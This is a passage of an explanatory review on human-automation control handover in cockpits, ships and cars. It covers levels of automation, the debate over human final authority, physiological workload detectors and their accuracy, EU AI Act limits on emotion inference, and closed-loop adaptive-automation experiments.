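# Who should decide when control passes from a stressed human to an automated system

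## What does it mean for control to pass, and who could decide it?

A pilot is flying an approach by hand over mountains after a late change of runway. The radio is busy, a warning light has come on, and the pilot is falling behind, missing a call and letting the aircraft drift from its intended height. An autopilot could hold height and heading while the pilot deals with the rest. Aircraft, warships and cars all carry automation that can relieve a person in this way, and someone or something has to decide when it takes over. The pilot might press a button, or the autopilot might engage by itself on signs that the pilot is struggling. Someone on the ground might order the switch, or a rule fixed years earlier might determine when it happens. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued since the 1970s over who or what should decide.

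### Trading control, and who starts the trade

Designers once fixed the division of work between person and machine at the design stage. Inagaki explained in *Adaptive Automation* (2003) that this is a problem because people tire, and a task that suits a rested operator may not suit the same operator hours later or under time pressure. Designers therefore have to decide who does each task and when.

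Control can move in two ways. In sharing, person and machine work on one task at the same time: power steering adds force to the driver's own, or the driver steers while the computer holds the speed. In trading, only one of them has the task at any moment, and it passes between them. Airline pilots trade control routinely, steering by hand at takeoff and giving navigation to the automation in the cruise. A takeover is the passing of the whole task from the person to the automation, and a handback is its return. (Driving researchers often use "takeover" the other way round, for a driver taking the wheel back.)

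Automation is adaptable if the person starts a change of control and adaptive if the system does. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is using adaptable automation despite the product's name. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) describes the adaptive alternative, in which the car would adjust its own level of automation to the driver's state and the surroundings, and lists choosing when to do so as a key challenge. Researchers use both words loosely. Inagaki, for example, writes "adaptive" whichever side starts the change. The side that starts a change also may not be the one that decides on it, since software can propose a takeover and let the pilot accept or refuse.

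Each arrangement has drawbacks. According to the review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), when the system makes the switch, people may accept automation less readily and may not know enough about the situation to carry on afterwards. If they make the switch themselves, the extra decision adds to their workload. The review also cites a 2022 summary of experiments in which people tended to prefer adaptable automation, though a preference is weak evidence about performance.

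### Workload and stress

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to what that person can give at the moment. The same landing approach can therefore be a moderate load for one pilot and close to the limit for another. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) concluded that automation tuned to an average pilot wastes the skill of a better one, who still has capacity to spare. They also described a model by Hancock and Chignell in which workload depends on how far the person feels from the goal, how much time reaching it will take, and how much effort that requires in the time available. In this model people manage their own load by planning ahead or putting off part of a task, so a person who has dropped part of a task may be coping sensibly.

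Stress is the response of body and mind to a demand or threat. It often accompanies high workload, but either can occur without the other. A pilot waiting to learn whether the landing gear has locked may be frightened with almost nothing to do, while another may be very busy and calm. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, list workload, fatigue and stress as separate properties of a user's "cognitive state". The difference matters in a takeover because removing a task relieves overload but may do little for fear, and could make matters worse if the frightened person then has nothing to do except watch.

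### What can set off a takeover

A trigger is the condition that starts a change of control. The simplest kind depends on an outside event, such as reaching a set altitude, a set time to impact, or an enemy aircraft coming within a given range. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a fighter whose defensive measures all become automatic when it begins an attack run. Such a trigger needs no sensors on the pilot because it does not depend on the pilot's condition. The designer assumes that the event will give the pilot too much work, and the system does not check whether it has.

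Performance-based triggers compare the operator's work with a standard and bring in automation when it falls short. Sometimes the software monitors a less important task, because people under pressure tend to neglect that one first. Even so, the evidence arrives only after the decline has begun. Le Blanc and Oxstrand (2014), in *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, raise a more basic problem. The operator in a highly automated control room mostly watches, so there may be little performance to measure.

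That gap is the main argument for state-based triggers, which usually rely on body signals such as heart rate, pupil size, eye movements, or the brain's electrical activity (EEG). These signals can be recorded continuously, even when the person touches nothing. Wilson, a contributor to Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013), described the usual procedure. Researchers record an operator, or a group of similar operators, in known conditions such as low and high workload. They use those recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. During the real task, the classifier estimates the operator's state from live signals. If it estimates that the operator needs help, it notifies the system that supplies the automation. Le Blanc and Oxstrand point out practical obstacles, including that the equipment can be bulky, each operator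 needs individual calibration, and one person's signals vary from day to day.

A trigger can also be based on a model of the operator. In one version, designers predict which phases of a job will overload people and assign more automation to those phases in advance. In another, which Inagaki describes, software infers the operator's intentions. It compares the operator's actions with scripts of known procedures, looks for a plan that would explain any action that fits no script, and treats any action still unexplained as a possible error. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that such a model is only as good as the theory behind it.

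Designers can combine these. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* describes a digital assistant for controllers whose triggers use current traffic, task load and controller readiness, along with the software's short-term predictions of all three. The assistant takes on only non-critical support tasks.

### Where human final authority ends

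The usual yardstick for how much a machine may do alone goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the simplified form that Inagaki reproduces, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything, with no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
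4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer chooses and acts without regard to the person.

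Inagaki puts the end of human final authority between levels 5 and 6. That may look odd, because at level 6 the person can still stop the action. What changes is the meaning of silence. At level 5 a pilot who does not answer keeps the task, and at level 6 a pilot who does not answer loses it. For an alert operator with time to think, the two may come to much the same thing. They come apart for someone who is overloaded, confused or unconscious, which is to say for the very people a takeover is supposed to help. (The numbers are not universal. Another ten-level scale from 1988, which Parasuraman and colleagues cite, puts action by consent at level 6.)

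The scale can describe both how independently the automation works once it has the task and how it comes to have the task, but these are different things. An autopilot may fly for hours without instruction and still engage only when a pilot presses the button. Disputes over takeovers are about "allocation authority", the power to say who does what. Sheridan himself set out to sharpen the distinction between this authority and the level of automation in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (2011).

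### Five jobs and the people who might do them

"The system takes over when the pilot is overloaded" covers at least four steps and omits a fifth. Something must sense the pilot or the situation, and something must interpret the sensor data, for instance as high workload. Someone or something must then decide whether that calls for a takeover, and the automation must act. In the fifth step, someone or something must end the takeover.

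Feigh and colleagues describe a system in which software does all five jobs. Sensors collect body signals, one module turns them into a workload level, and another combines that level with the current tasks, determines that the most important one is at risk, and gives the less important ones to the automation. When the important task is over, the same module restores normal operation. A different designer could have the software stop after the second job and show the workload level to a person. Judging that a pilot is overloaded is separate from deciding that the automation should take over, because an overloaded pilot may still be better at the task than the automation, though the word "overloaded" can make the two seem like one step. When to end the takeover is also a separate decision, since a person who agreed to give up a task has not necessarily agreed on when to get it back.

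The deciding could fall to any of five parties.

| Who decides | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator at the time | During the task | A driver switches on cruise control |
| The operator beforehand | Before the task | A pilot sets personal rules for a mission |
| Another person | Before or during the task | A ship's commander sets the rules for the crew's weapons |
| A designer or regulator, through a fixed rule | Often years before | A fighter pulls up by itself if a crash into terrain is near and the pilot ignores the warning |
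| The automation | During the task | Software estimates that the operator is overloaded and takes some of the work |

The commander in the table comes from Parasuraman and colleagues' description of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. The commander sets a "doctrine", a small set of rules for the current situation. Depending on the mode, the crew may control everything, the system may prepare a missile when an enemy aircraft comes within a given range but leave a sailor to press the fire button, or the system may defend the ship without anyone intervening.

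The last two rows of the table differ in how much is still undecided when the moment comes. The distinction can blur, because all software follows rules that somebody wrote, so one could say that a designer always decides. But anyone can work out in advance what a rule like "below this altitude" will lead to, while nobody can list every combination of heartbeats and brain signals that a trained classifier will treat as overload. The Aegis designers seem to have had this difference in mind, since they kept the rule base small and deliberately unsophisticated so that the person planning with it could understand its consequences.

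### The dilemma

The idea that the machine might start a change of control came from a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. In recollections quoted by Inagaki, William Rouse wrote that the investigators first cared mainly about getting the technology to work. Then they found situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course, but the two courses conflicted. That led them to ask why a task should belong permanently to either. Pilots who heard the proposal in 1974 and 1975 responded with anything from careful warnings to ridicule. The research continued in the Pilot's Associate, a joint programme of the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to build cooperating programs that would assess the situation, respond to threats and inform the pilot. Its designers generally required the pilot's consent.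 Parasuraman and colleagues report that the designers envisaged the system acting without consent only where doing nothing would bring immediate disaster.

In 1988, Rouse argued against relying on the person's consent. People most need an aid when their task is most demanding, and at that moment, he wrote, they have "few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Somebody with enough attention to instruct and supervise the machine could probably do the task with little help. In the longer passage quoted in Prinzel's *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design* (2003), Rouse therefore thought it "quite likely" that the aid would have to start some of the changes itself. The argument is strongest when calling for help is laborious, as when a pilot must reprogram a flight computer during a descent. It is somewhat weaker when help is one button away, though even then the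 pilot has to notice the need for it.

The opposing principle is that a human must keep final authority. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) based this principle on the pilot's responsibility for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings concluded that automation should leave the pilot in command, which requires keeping the pilot involved and informed. Billings also gave a practical reason, which is that people can cope with failures that no designer foresaw. In 1994, Billings and David Woods applied the principle to adaptive automation. Prinzel quotes them calling such automation "a potentially serious threat" to the authority that pilots need.

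One of Billings's principles is that automated systems should monitor the human operator, because humans also fail, and in ways that nobody can predict. He and Rouse disagree about what the system may do with what it observes.

Both arrangements add to the operator's burden, so that burden alone doesn't favor either side. Asking for help takes attention, but if a fallible computer has the authority to take the task, Inagaki notes, the operator may also have to monitor the computer. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) warns of people so overloaded that they are held responsible for automated actions they could not possibly control. A pilot can end up in that position when the computer takes over without consent, or when the pilot has a veto but no time to use it.

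Inagaki thought that settling the matter would take experiments, simulations and mathematical models as well as argument. Rouse showed that having to decide at the worst moment puts a heavy burden on the person in trouble, but it doesn't follow that the machine has to decide. Somebody less busy could do it, or the pilot could do it before takeoff. A pilot who sets the conditions for the handover on the ground has exercised authority in a sense that Billings might accept, though the flight may go differently than the pilot expected.

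## Can a machine tell that a person is overloaded?

Rouse's case for letting the aid start a change of control assumes that the aid can detect when its operator is in difficulty. Sensors measure overload only indirectly, through signals such as voltage on the scalp or sweat on the wrist. Software then removes interference, reduces the remaining signal to a number, compares it with a reference value, and reports overload if the gap is large enough. Each step takes time and involves a choice that another designer might have made differently.

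### The engagement index

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built one of the early systems of this kind in 1995. It used EEG signals from the scalp to calculate an index of how engaged a person was and switched a task between person and computer when the index changed. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, with enough detail to follow each step from the electrode readings to the decision about whether to switch control.

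They attached four electrodes to the top and back of each participant's head and sampled the signals 200 times a second, in blocks of 2.56 seconds. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, gave the power in three bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). The software expressed each band as a percentage of total power and combined the three:

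engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta activity tends to be stronger in an alert person, and alpha and theta in a relaxed or drowsy one. The index is 20 times beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power, so a higher value indicates more engagement. If beta makes up 20% of the power and alpha and theta together make up 50%, the index is 20 × 20 / 50, or 8. If beta rises to 24% and alpha and theta fall to 40%, the index rises to 12. In earlier studies it ranged from about 2 to 20.

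The first index value needs 20 seconds of data, and the software then recalculates the index every 2 seconds from the most recent 20 seconds. It leaves out any block whose voltage exceeds a threshold by more than 25%, because blinks and muscle movements produce large voltages unrelated to engagement. Each participant's baseline was their average index during a 20-minute practice session, so an index of 8 could be high for one person and low for another.

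The 20-second window steadies the reading but also delays it. If a pilot's engagement jumps, half of the data in the window 10 seconds later still comes from before the jump, so the index has moved only about halfway. Even with updates every 2 seconds, the index takes about 20 seconds to reflect the jump fully, and an airliner on approach covers more than a kilometre in that time.

A larger difficulty is that engagement differs from overload. Somebody absorbed in a task that is going well may score as high as somebody who can no longer keep up. The formula estimates engagement, so a designer who uses it to detect overload has to assume that the two are linked.

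### What other signals add

Heart signals are easier to collect. The time between heartbeats varies a little, and usually varies less during mental effort. In *Pilot mental workload analysis in the A320 traffic pattern*, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2025) used this variability and minimum heart rate to train software to classify pilots' workload in simulated airliner flights. Breathing, exertion and fright also affect these measurements.

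Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also widen in dim light, so pupil size is hard to interpret when an aircraft flies in and out of cloud. Skin conductance rises with sweat gland activity, so it follows arousal of any kind, pleasant or not. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions*, Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues (2026) found that student pilots' skin conductance and skin temperature rose steadily during real training flights, and that the students reported more exhaustion after landing. That pattern fits accumulating fatigue, but a warming cockpit could also have contributed to the rise in skin conductance and temperature.

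Eye closure is the most direct of these signals, but it indicates drowsiness. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed. It could help identify a driver who is falling asleep, but an overloaded driver's eyes are usually open.

Near-infrared sensors estimate brain activity from blood oxygen near the brain's surface. According to the *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, these sensors tolerate movement better than EEG and pick up less interference from the eyes. But hair absorbs the light, so they work best on the forehead, and blood flow lags behind brain activity.

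A machine-learned classifier can combine many such measurements without a formula written in advance. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested how much each kind of sensor contributes. Thirty-one people wore six kinds while doing simulated cockpit tasks. To measure their situation awareness, the experimenters froze the simulation every couple of minutes and asked what was happening and what would happen next. EEG and eye tracking predicted the answers best, while skin conductance, breathing and heart signals did much worse. All six kinds of sensor together accounted for about 41% of the variation in overall scores, and EEG with eye tracking alone for about 48%. The models were tested on new observations, but from people whose other data had helped to train them. Smith and colleagues concluded that the signals contain real information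 but that it "may not yet be useful at an engineering level". Losing track of a situation is not the same as overload, but a takeover might help a pilot who has lost track.

### Why a reading can be wrong

Some of the delay in detecting overload comes from the body. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski point out that the body reacts to a rise in workload, so its signals appear only after the rise has begun. They add that signs of high workload don't necessarily accompany poor performance, because people put in extra effort when a task gets harder. A surgeon with a racing heart may be operating very well, and software that intervened because of the racing heart would interrupt the surgeon while the extra effort was helping.

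People also differ from one another. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites brain-imaging studies of how activity in different regions rises and falls together, which found that the patterns of one person doing two different tasks are often more alike than those of two people doing the same task. A classifier can therefore mistake the peculiarities of the people in its training data for signs of workload. Calibrating the software to each operator helps, but as Le Blanc and Oxstrand noted, the same person's signals also change from one day to the next. A baseline recorded on Monday, when the operator is rested, may not suit the following Friday night.

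Movement adds noise to EEG signals. Smith and colleagues report that their gel-based EEG electrodes often took longer to fit than any other sensor and were very sensitive to motion, so they are hard to use on anyone who can't sit still. Laboratories can remove much of the noise afterwards. For the recordings in Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, researchers separated each signal into components, inspected them, and removed those that came from blinks or muscles. Nobody can do that by hand during a landing, so a live system has to rely on automatic cleaning or accept more noise.

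Classifiers are trained on labelled examples, and researchers usually label the task because they have no independent way to label the person's state. Kyprakis and colleagues state that their "easy" and "hard" labels describe the difficulty setting of the task and are not direct measurements of anyone's workload. In two of the data sets that Zhang and colleagues used, the low-workload condition was rest. A classifier that separates rest from mental arithmetic has learned to tell whether someone is working, but not whether that person can no longer cope.

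Performance measures avoid part of this problem because they record what the person does. They register trouble late, partly because extra effort can keep results steady while the person's reserves run down. Laboratory experiments often add an artificial second task to get an earlier sign, but de Greef and Arciszewski consider this impractical in real work. They also note that outside the laboratory there is often no agreed right answer against which to score an operator in the moment. A naval officer who hasn't yet identified an aircraft may be overloaded or sensibly waiting for more data.

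Body signals and performance scores are worth combining because they fail in different ways. Body signals can indicate overload in someone who is coping, and performance scores can look normal when someone is about to stop coping. De Greef and Arciszewski combined operator performance with a model of the task's demands, based on the number and type of ships and aircraft the crew has to follow. A combination still needs a rule for cases where the measures disagree, and sensors can't provide that rule.

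### How accurate detectors are

Recent studies of overload detectors report accuracies from 29% to 98%. Much of that range depends on whether researchers test a detector on people whose recordings also helped to train it or on people who are new to it. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) explains that testing on the same people gives optimistic results because short stretches of one person's recording can end up in both the training and test data, which lets the software exploit quirks of that person's signal.

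Zhang and colleagues tested one method on both known and new people. For known people, they trained the software on the earlier part of each person's recording and tested it on the last part. For new people, they tested it on someone left out of the training. Accuracy was lower for new people, falling from 96% to 81% in telling rest from multitasking, and from 87.5% to 75% in telling rest from mental arithmetic. The third data set came from eight air traffic controllers in simulated scenarios with five levels of workload, from rest to handling an emergency. Accuracy on this set fell from 82% to 29%, when random guessing would score 20%. The twelve other methods in the study scored between 20% and 26% on new controllers. The small number of controllers may explain part of the drop, but this test is the closest of the three to what a real detector would have to do.

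Kyprakis and colleagues trained and tested a very small model using data from 11 participants, who did easy and hard versions of a reasoning test, a numerical task and a video game. The model reached 74.75% accuracy on new people. This figure is probably too high, because they reported the best accuracy the model reached for each new person at any point in its training, and nobody could choose that point in advance for a real operator. The model computes an answer in only 0.08 milliseconds on a graphics card, but that excludes the time needed to record the 10 seconds of signal it analyses and to clean that signal.

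Field results are scarcer. According to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft*, most EEG research on pilots' workload has taken place in simulators. One simulator study it cites reached 82.6% on new pilots. But in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 22 pilots in real flight, using six gel-free electrodes.

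*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which four men wore wristbands while supervising a partly automated car on public roads. The researchers used the wristband data to train software to sort the drivers' awareness into four levels. The models averaged 92.68% accuracy when trained and tested on the same driver, but 54% when trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth. The first figure should be read as an overestimate because the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows that began 3 seconds apart, then divided the windows at random between training and testing. Neighbouring windows share 27 of their 30 seconds, so much of the test data nearly duplicated the training data. The models tested on new drivers also performed unevenly, detecting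 96% of the lowest-awareness moments for one driver and 49% for another.

| Study | Setting | What the software had to tell apart | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Laboratory, 48 people | Rest and multitasking | 96% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Laboratory, 36 people | Rest and mental arithmetic | 87.5% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated air traffic control, 8 controllers | Five levels of workload | 82% | 29% |
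| Kyprakis and colleagues | Laboratory, 11 people | Easy and hard tasks | Not tested | 75% |
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues | Public roads, 4 drivers | Four levels of awareness | 93% | 54% |

Research on drowsiness has the same problem. *Innovative Driver Monitoring Systems and On-Board-Vehicle Devices in a Smart-Road Scenario*, a review of the field, reports accuracies of 98% from heart-rate variability and 96% from skin conductance. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* tested eye-closure measures only on drivers who were not in the training data. Accuracy was modest and varied from driver to driver, and the paper warns against treating the method as ready for use.

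A detector that has not been calibrated to its operator can reasonably be expected to distinguish two clearly different conditions with 75% to 80% accuracy, but it does much worse at finer distinctions. A calibrated detector may reach 90%, though the road study recorded each driver in a single intensive session, so it provides little evidence of how well calibration lasts from day to day.

### Why most alarms can be false

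Even a detector that is right 90% of the time can raise more false alarms than true ones, because overload is rare. Suppose that an operator is overloaded 5% of the time, and that the detector catches 90% of the overloaded moments and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Take 1,000 moments. The operator is overloaded in 50 of them, and the detector catches 45. In the other 950 the operator is coping, and the detector raises 95 false alarms. That makes 140 alarms in all, of which 45 are true:

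0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

About two in three alarms are false, even though the detector is right nine times out of ten. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since the operator is overloaded in only 5 of the 860 moments without one. If the detector is right 75% of the time whether or not the operator is overloaded, which is closer to the results for new people, only about 14% of its alarms are true. For nine in ten alarms to be true while the detector still catches 90% of overloads, it would have to be right about 99.5% of the time when the operator is coping.

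Designers can increase the share of alarms that are true without a better sensor. They can wait for several alarms in a row before acting, although this adds delay, and readings from overlapping windows tend to repeat the same mistake. They can also use the detector only in phases when overload is common. In a phase when the operator is overloaded half the time, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be true. The estimate then depends largely on the outside situation, and the body signals refine it.

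Whether a 32% chance of being right is good enough depends on what the alarm triggers. An operator who is coping can glance at a warning and dismiss it, although people who get frequent false warnings learn to ignore the true ones. If a false alarm triggers a takeover, a pilot who was flying well has to notice that the system has taken the task, work out why, and get it back, which could cause the overload that the system was supposed to relieve.

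With 45 true alarms for every 95 false ones, automatic takeovers do more good than harm only if the average false one does less than about 47% as much harm as the average true one does good. Taking over a routine fuel check might meet that condition, since little goes wrong if the computer does it unnecessarily, but taking the controls during a crosswind landing might not. If a missed overload may kill people while a false alarm merely annoys them, even a poor detector can be worth acting on. That judgment depends on how harmless the takeover is, which the detector's accuracy can't establish.

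### What European law lets an employer infer

European Union law also limits what such a system may infer about a person. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the later "Omnibus" amendments left it in place.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions define a workplace broadly enough to cover cars, mobile sites and the self-employed, so a lorry cab or a cockpit would count. The ban concerns inferences from biometric data, which under the guidelines includes EEG, heartbeats and eye tracking. *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding.

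The ban doesn't cover fatigue detection. The Act's introductory text classes fatigue, like pain, as a physical state and gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The Commission's example is a system that alerts the pilot or driver and suggests a break. That example doesn't include a system that takes the controls, but since the rule depends on what the software infers, a fatigue detector should stay outside the ban even if it also takes the controls.

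It is less clear whether the ban covers stress. The guidelines interpret "emotions" broadly and give anxiousness, detected by eye tracking during an online exam, as an example of what is banned. A detector of fear or anxiety at work would therefore probably need the safety exception, which the guidelines interpret narrowly. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the safety reason must concern life and health rather than, say, protecting property. The employer must show an explicit need, limit the system to what is necessary and proportionate, and use the data for nothing else. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify for the exception. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) likewise concludes that software to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

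Under the Act, an airline would have a much better case for detecting a pilot's panic to prevent a crash than for tracking its pilots' stress over a season. It could not pass the panic readings to the managers who decide on promotions. Even a permitted system that infers emotions counts as "high-risk", which brings further obligations.

Workload, the state most of these detectors are meant to measure, appears on neither list. It is not obviously an emotion, and it is not a physical state in the way that fatigue is. The guidelines treat using an emotion-recognition system to infer students' interest and attention as prohibited, which is close to what an engagement index does. They also count vocational schools as educational institutions, so a flying school that used the index on its students would be wise to rely on the safety exception. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the line between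 emotion and fatigue thin as well, since both can produce the same expressions. Similarly, a faster pulse looks much the same whether the pilot is frightened, which the law treats as an emotion, or working hard.

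## Does switching automation on body signals or performance help?

A detector that is often wrong could still be worth having if people do better with it than without it. Researchers test this in closed-loop experiments, where software estimates the operator's state and switches the automation accordingly. The switch changes what the operator is doing, which affects the next estimate. Much of the early work took place at NASA's Langley Research Center, where Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built their engagement-index system in 1995.

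### Correcting a drift or amplifying it

Pope's team had several candidate formulas for engagement but no direct measure to check them against. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) explains that they instead tested each formula by running it in a loop that they could wire in two opposite ways.

With negative feedback, the loop corrects a drift in the index. The software takes over a task when the index rises, leaving the person to watch, and hands it back when the index falls. With positive feedback, the loop amplifies a drift. The person gets the task when the index rises and loses it when the index falls, so someone whose attention is fading gets even less to do.

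If doing the task raises the index and watching lowers it, control should change often under negative feedback, because each handback raises the index until the software takes the task again, and each takeover lowers it until the software returns the task. Under positive feedback, a person who has the task becomes more engaged and therefore keeps it, so control should stay on one side for longer and more irregular periods. If the index were only noise, reversing the feedback would not change the number of switches. The best formula for the index is therefore the one for which reversing the feedback changes that number most. In Pope's experiment, that was the ratio of beta power to alpha and theta power, which later studies adopted.

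Passing this test shows only that the index responds to the difference between doing a task and watching it, so an index that merely registered hand movements would pass too. Pope's study also had only six participants, and it reported how often control switched but not whether anyone performed better.

Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 students and also measured performance. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target, with twelve students assigned to each of three formulas. Each student did three 16-minute sessions, in which the feedback alternated between negative and positive every four minutes. Only Pope's preferred formula consistently produced more switches under negative feedback than under positive. Average tracking error was 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive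 feedback (12.03).

That is a small gain over a loop designed to make matters worse. Technical problems also left Freeman with performance data for only 18 of the students. The gain did not depend significantly on the formula. If it came from following engagement, the formula that passed the switching test should have produced most of it. But with six people per formula, Freeman could easily have missed a difference.

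### Would help at any time have done as well?

When software uses a person's body signals or performance to time the switch to automation, performance may improve for reasons other than good timing. Regular rests from the task might help whenever they come, and regular spells of manual work might keep people alert. Several studies had found that switching between manual and automated control on a fixed schedule improved performance. To test the timing, an experimenter needs a comparison group that gets the same help at moments unrelated to their own state.

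Prinzel and colleagues used two such groups. They divided 36 students into adaptive, yoked and random groups of 12. In the adaptive group, each student's own EEG controlled the switching. Each yoked student got the exact schedule recorded from one adaptive student, regardless of their own EEG. The random group got about as many switches as the adaptive group, but in random order. Every student did one 16-minute session with each wiring, tracking with a joystick while counting occasional high tones among low ones.

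The researchers had also corrected a flaw in the earlier system. Pope and Freeman had switched control according to whether the index was rising or falling, so a drowsy person who became slightly less drowsy could lose the task to the automation. The new version compared the index with the person's own baseline.

| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
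| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

Lower figures are better in both columns, and each figure averages the two wirings. The adaptive group did best under negative feedback, with lower tracking error and workload ratings than any other group under either wiring. It scored 94.3 for counting tones, against 87.3 for the yoked group and 85.0 for the random group. When the researchers reversed the wiring, the adaptive group's score fell to 83.3, no better than the others'. The sensors and the index had not changed, so the benefit depended on how the software used the reading.

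The yoked group rules out several other explanations. Its members had the same number of switches, total time with automation, and pattern of long and short spells as the adaptive group. The only difference was that their switches were unrelated to their own state. If rest or variety had produced the benefit, they should have benefited as much.

But a yoked schedule may itself hurt performance, because it can take a task from someone who is doing well and return it to someone who is not ready. The difference of 2.5 points in tracking error may therefore combine a benefit from good timing with harm from bad timing. No group in the experiment kept the task throughout, so the results can't separate the two effects. Participants also had no button to choose for themselves when to switch.

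In *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding* (Wilson and Russell, 2007), participants operated simulated drones, a more complex job than following a marker. An artificial neural network used each operator's body signals to distinguish high from low workload in real time. When it detected high workload, the system provided aid. In other runs, operators got aid at random times or none at all.

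Operators performed significantly better with aid triggered by their body signals than without aid, and the improvement was significantly greater than with aid at random times. The triggered aid therefore did more than avoid the harm of bad timing. Wilson and Russell also compared starting aid at a task difficulty chosen for each operator with starting it at the group average. The individual levels worked better, which fits the warning by Parasuraman and colleagues about automation tuned to an average pilot.

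This is probably the best evidence that a state-based trigger can help. But the classifier was fitted to known operators, and detectors do much worse on people they weren't fitted to. The experimenters also created the high workload by making the task harder. A trigger that followed the task's difficulty, with no sensors on the operator, might have switched on the aid at much the same moments, and a comparison with aid given at random times can't rule that out.

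### Triggers that use performance

In *Adaptive Automation of a Dynamic Control Task Based on Secondary Task Workload Measurement*, Kaber and Riley (1999) had participants deal with targets on a display while also doing a less important second task. The researchers used performance on the second task as an early warning, estimating workload from it to determine when the main task needed automation. Performance on the main task improved.

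The method needs no electrodes, but the second task used to measure how much work a person can take also adds to their workload. In a real cockpit or control room, that task would have to be something the operator does anyway, such as answering routine radio calls.

Few experiments compare a performance trigger directly with a body-signal trigger. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared a performance trigger with a heart-rate trigger. Each trigger either handed over the whole function or changed only part of the division of work. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall. But when heart rate triggered a partial change, participants made about 114% more errors than in the other three combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

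When heart rate triggered a complete handover, the results were about as good as with either performance trigger, so performance triggers are not necessarily better. The amount of work handed over evidently matters as well as the signal, and a general verdict on heart-rate triggers would be misleading. One possible explanation is that a partial handover based on a noisy signal leaves people unsure which parts of the job are still theirs, although the error counts can't confirm this.

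### Combining the situation with the person

A hybrid trigger uses both the outside situation and the operator's state. Park, Trafton and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive automation and cue invocation*, tested one that started automation based on critical events and on where the operator was directing attention, which they inferred from eye movements. Attention matters because an event may need no intervention if the operator has noticed it and is dealing with it, but may be dangerous if the operator has not looked at it.

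People made fewer errors with the hybrid trigger than with a deliberately inaccurate one. Like the comparison with random aid, this suggests that timing matters. The comparison with a trigger that used critical events alone was less clear-cut. The event trigger started the automation earlier than the hybrid one, and participants made more memory and planning errors with it but fewer perceptual errors.

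The choice between these triggers depends partly on which errors the job can tolerate. A missed blip on a radar screen may be worse than a badly ordered plan, or the reverse. The simpler trigger is still a viable alternative to eye tracking, and it doesn't need a camera pointed at the operator's eyes.

### A robot that reads its operator

*Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied a state-based trigger to the remote control of two robot arms. Participants used a pair of handles and a camera view to do three jobs: putting blocks in a cup, fitting test tubes into a rack, and inserting a block into a tube. When the assistance started, software took full control of one arm and moved it towards the object, while the person kept control of the other.

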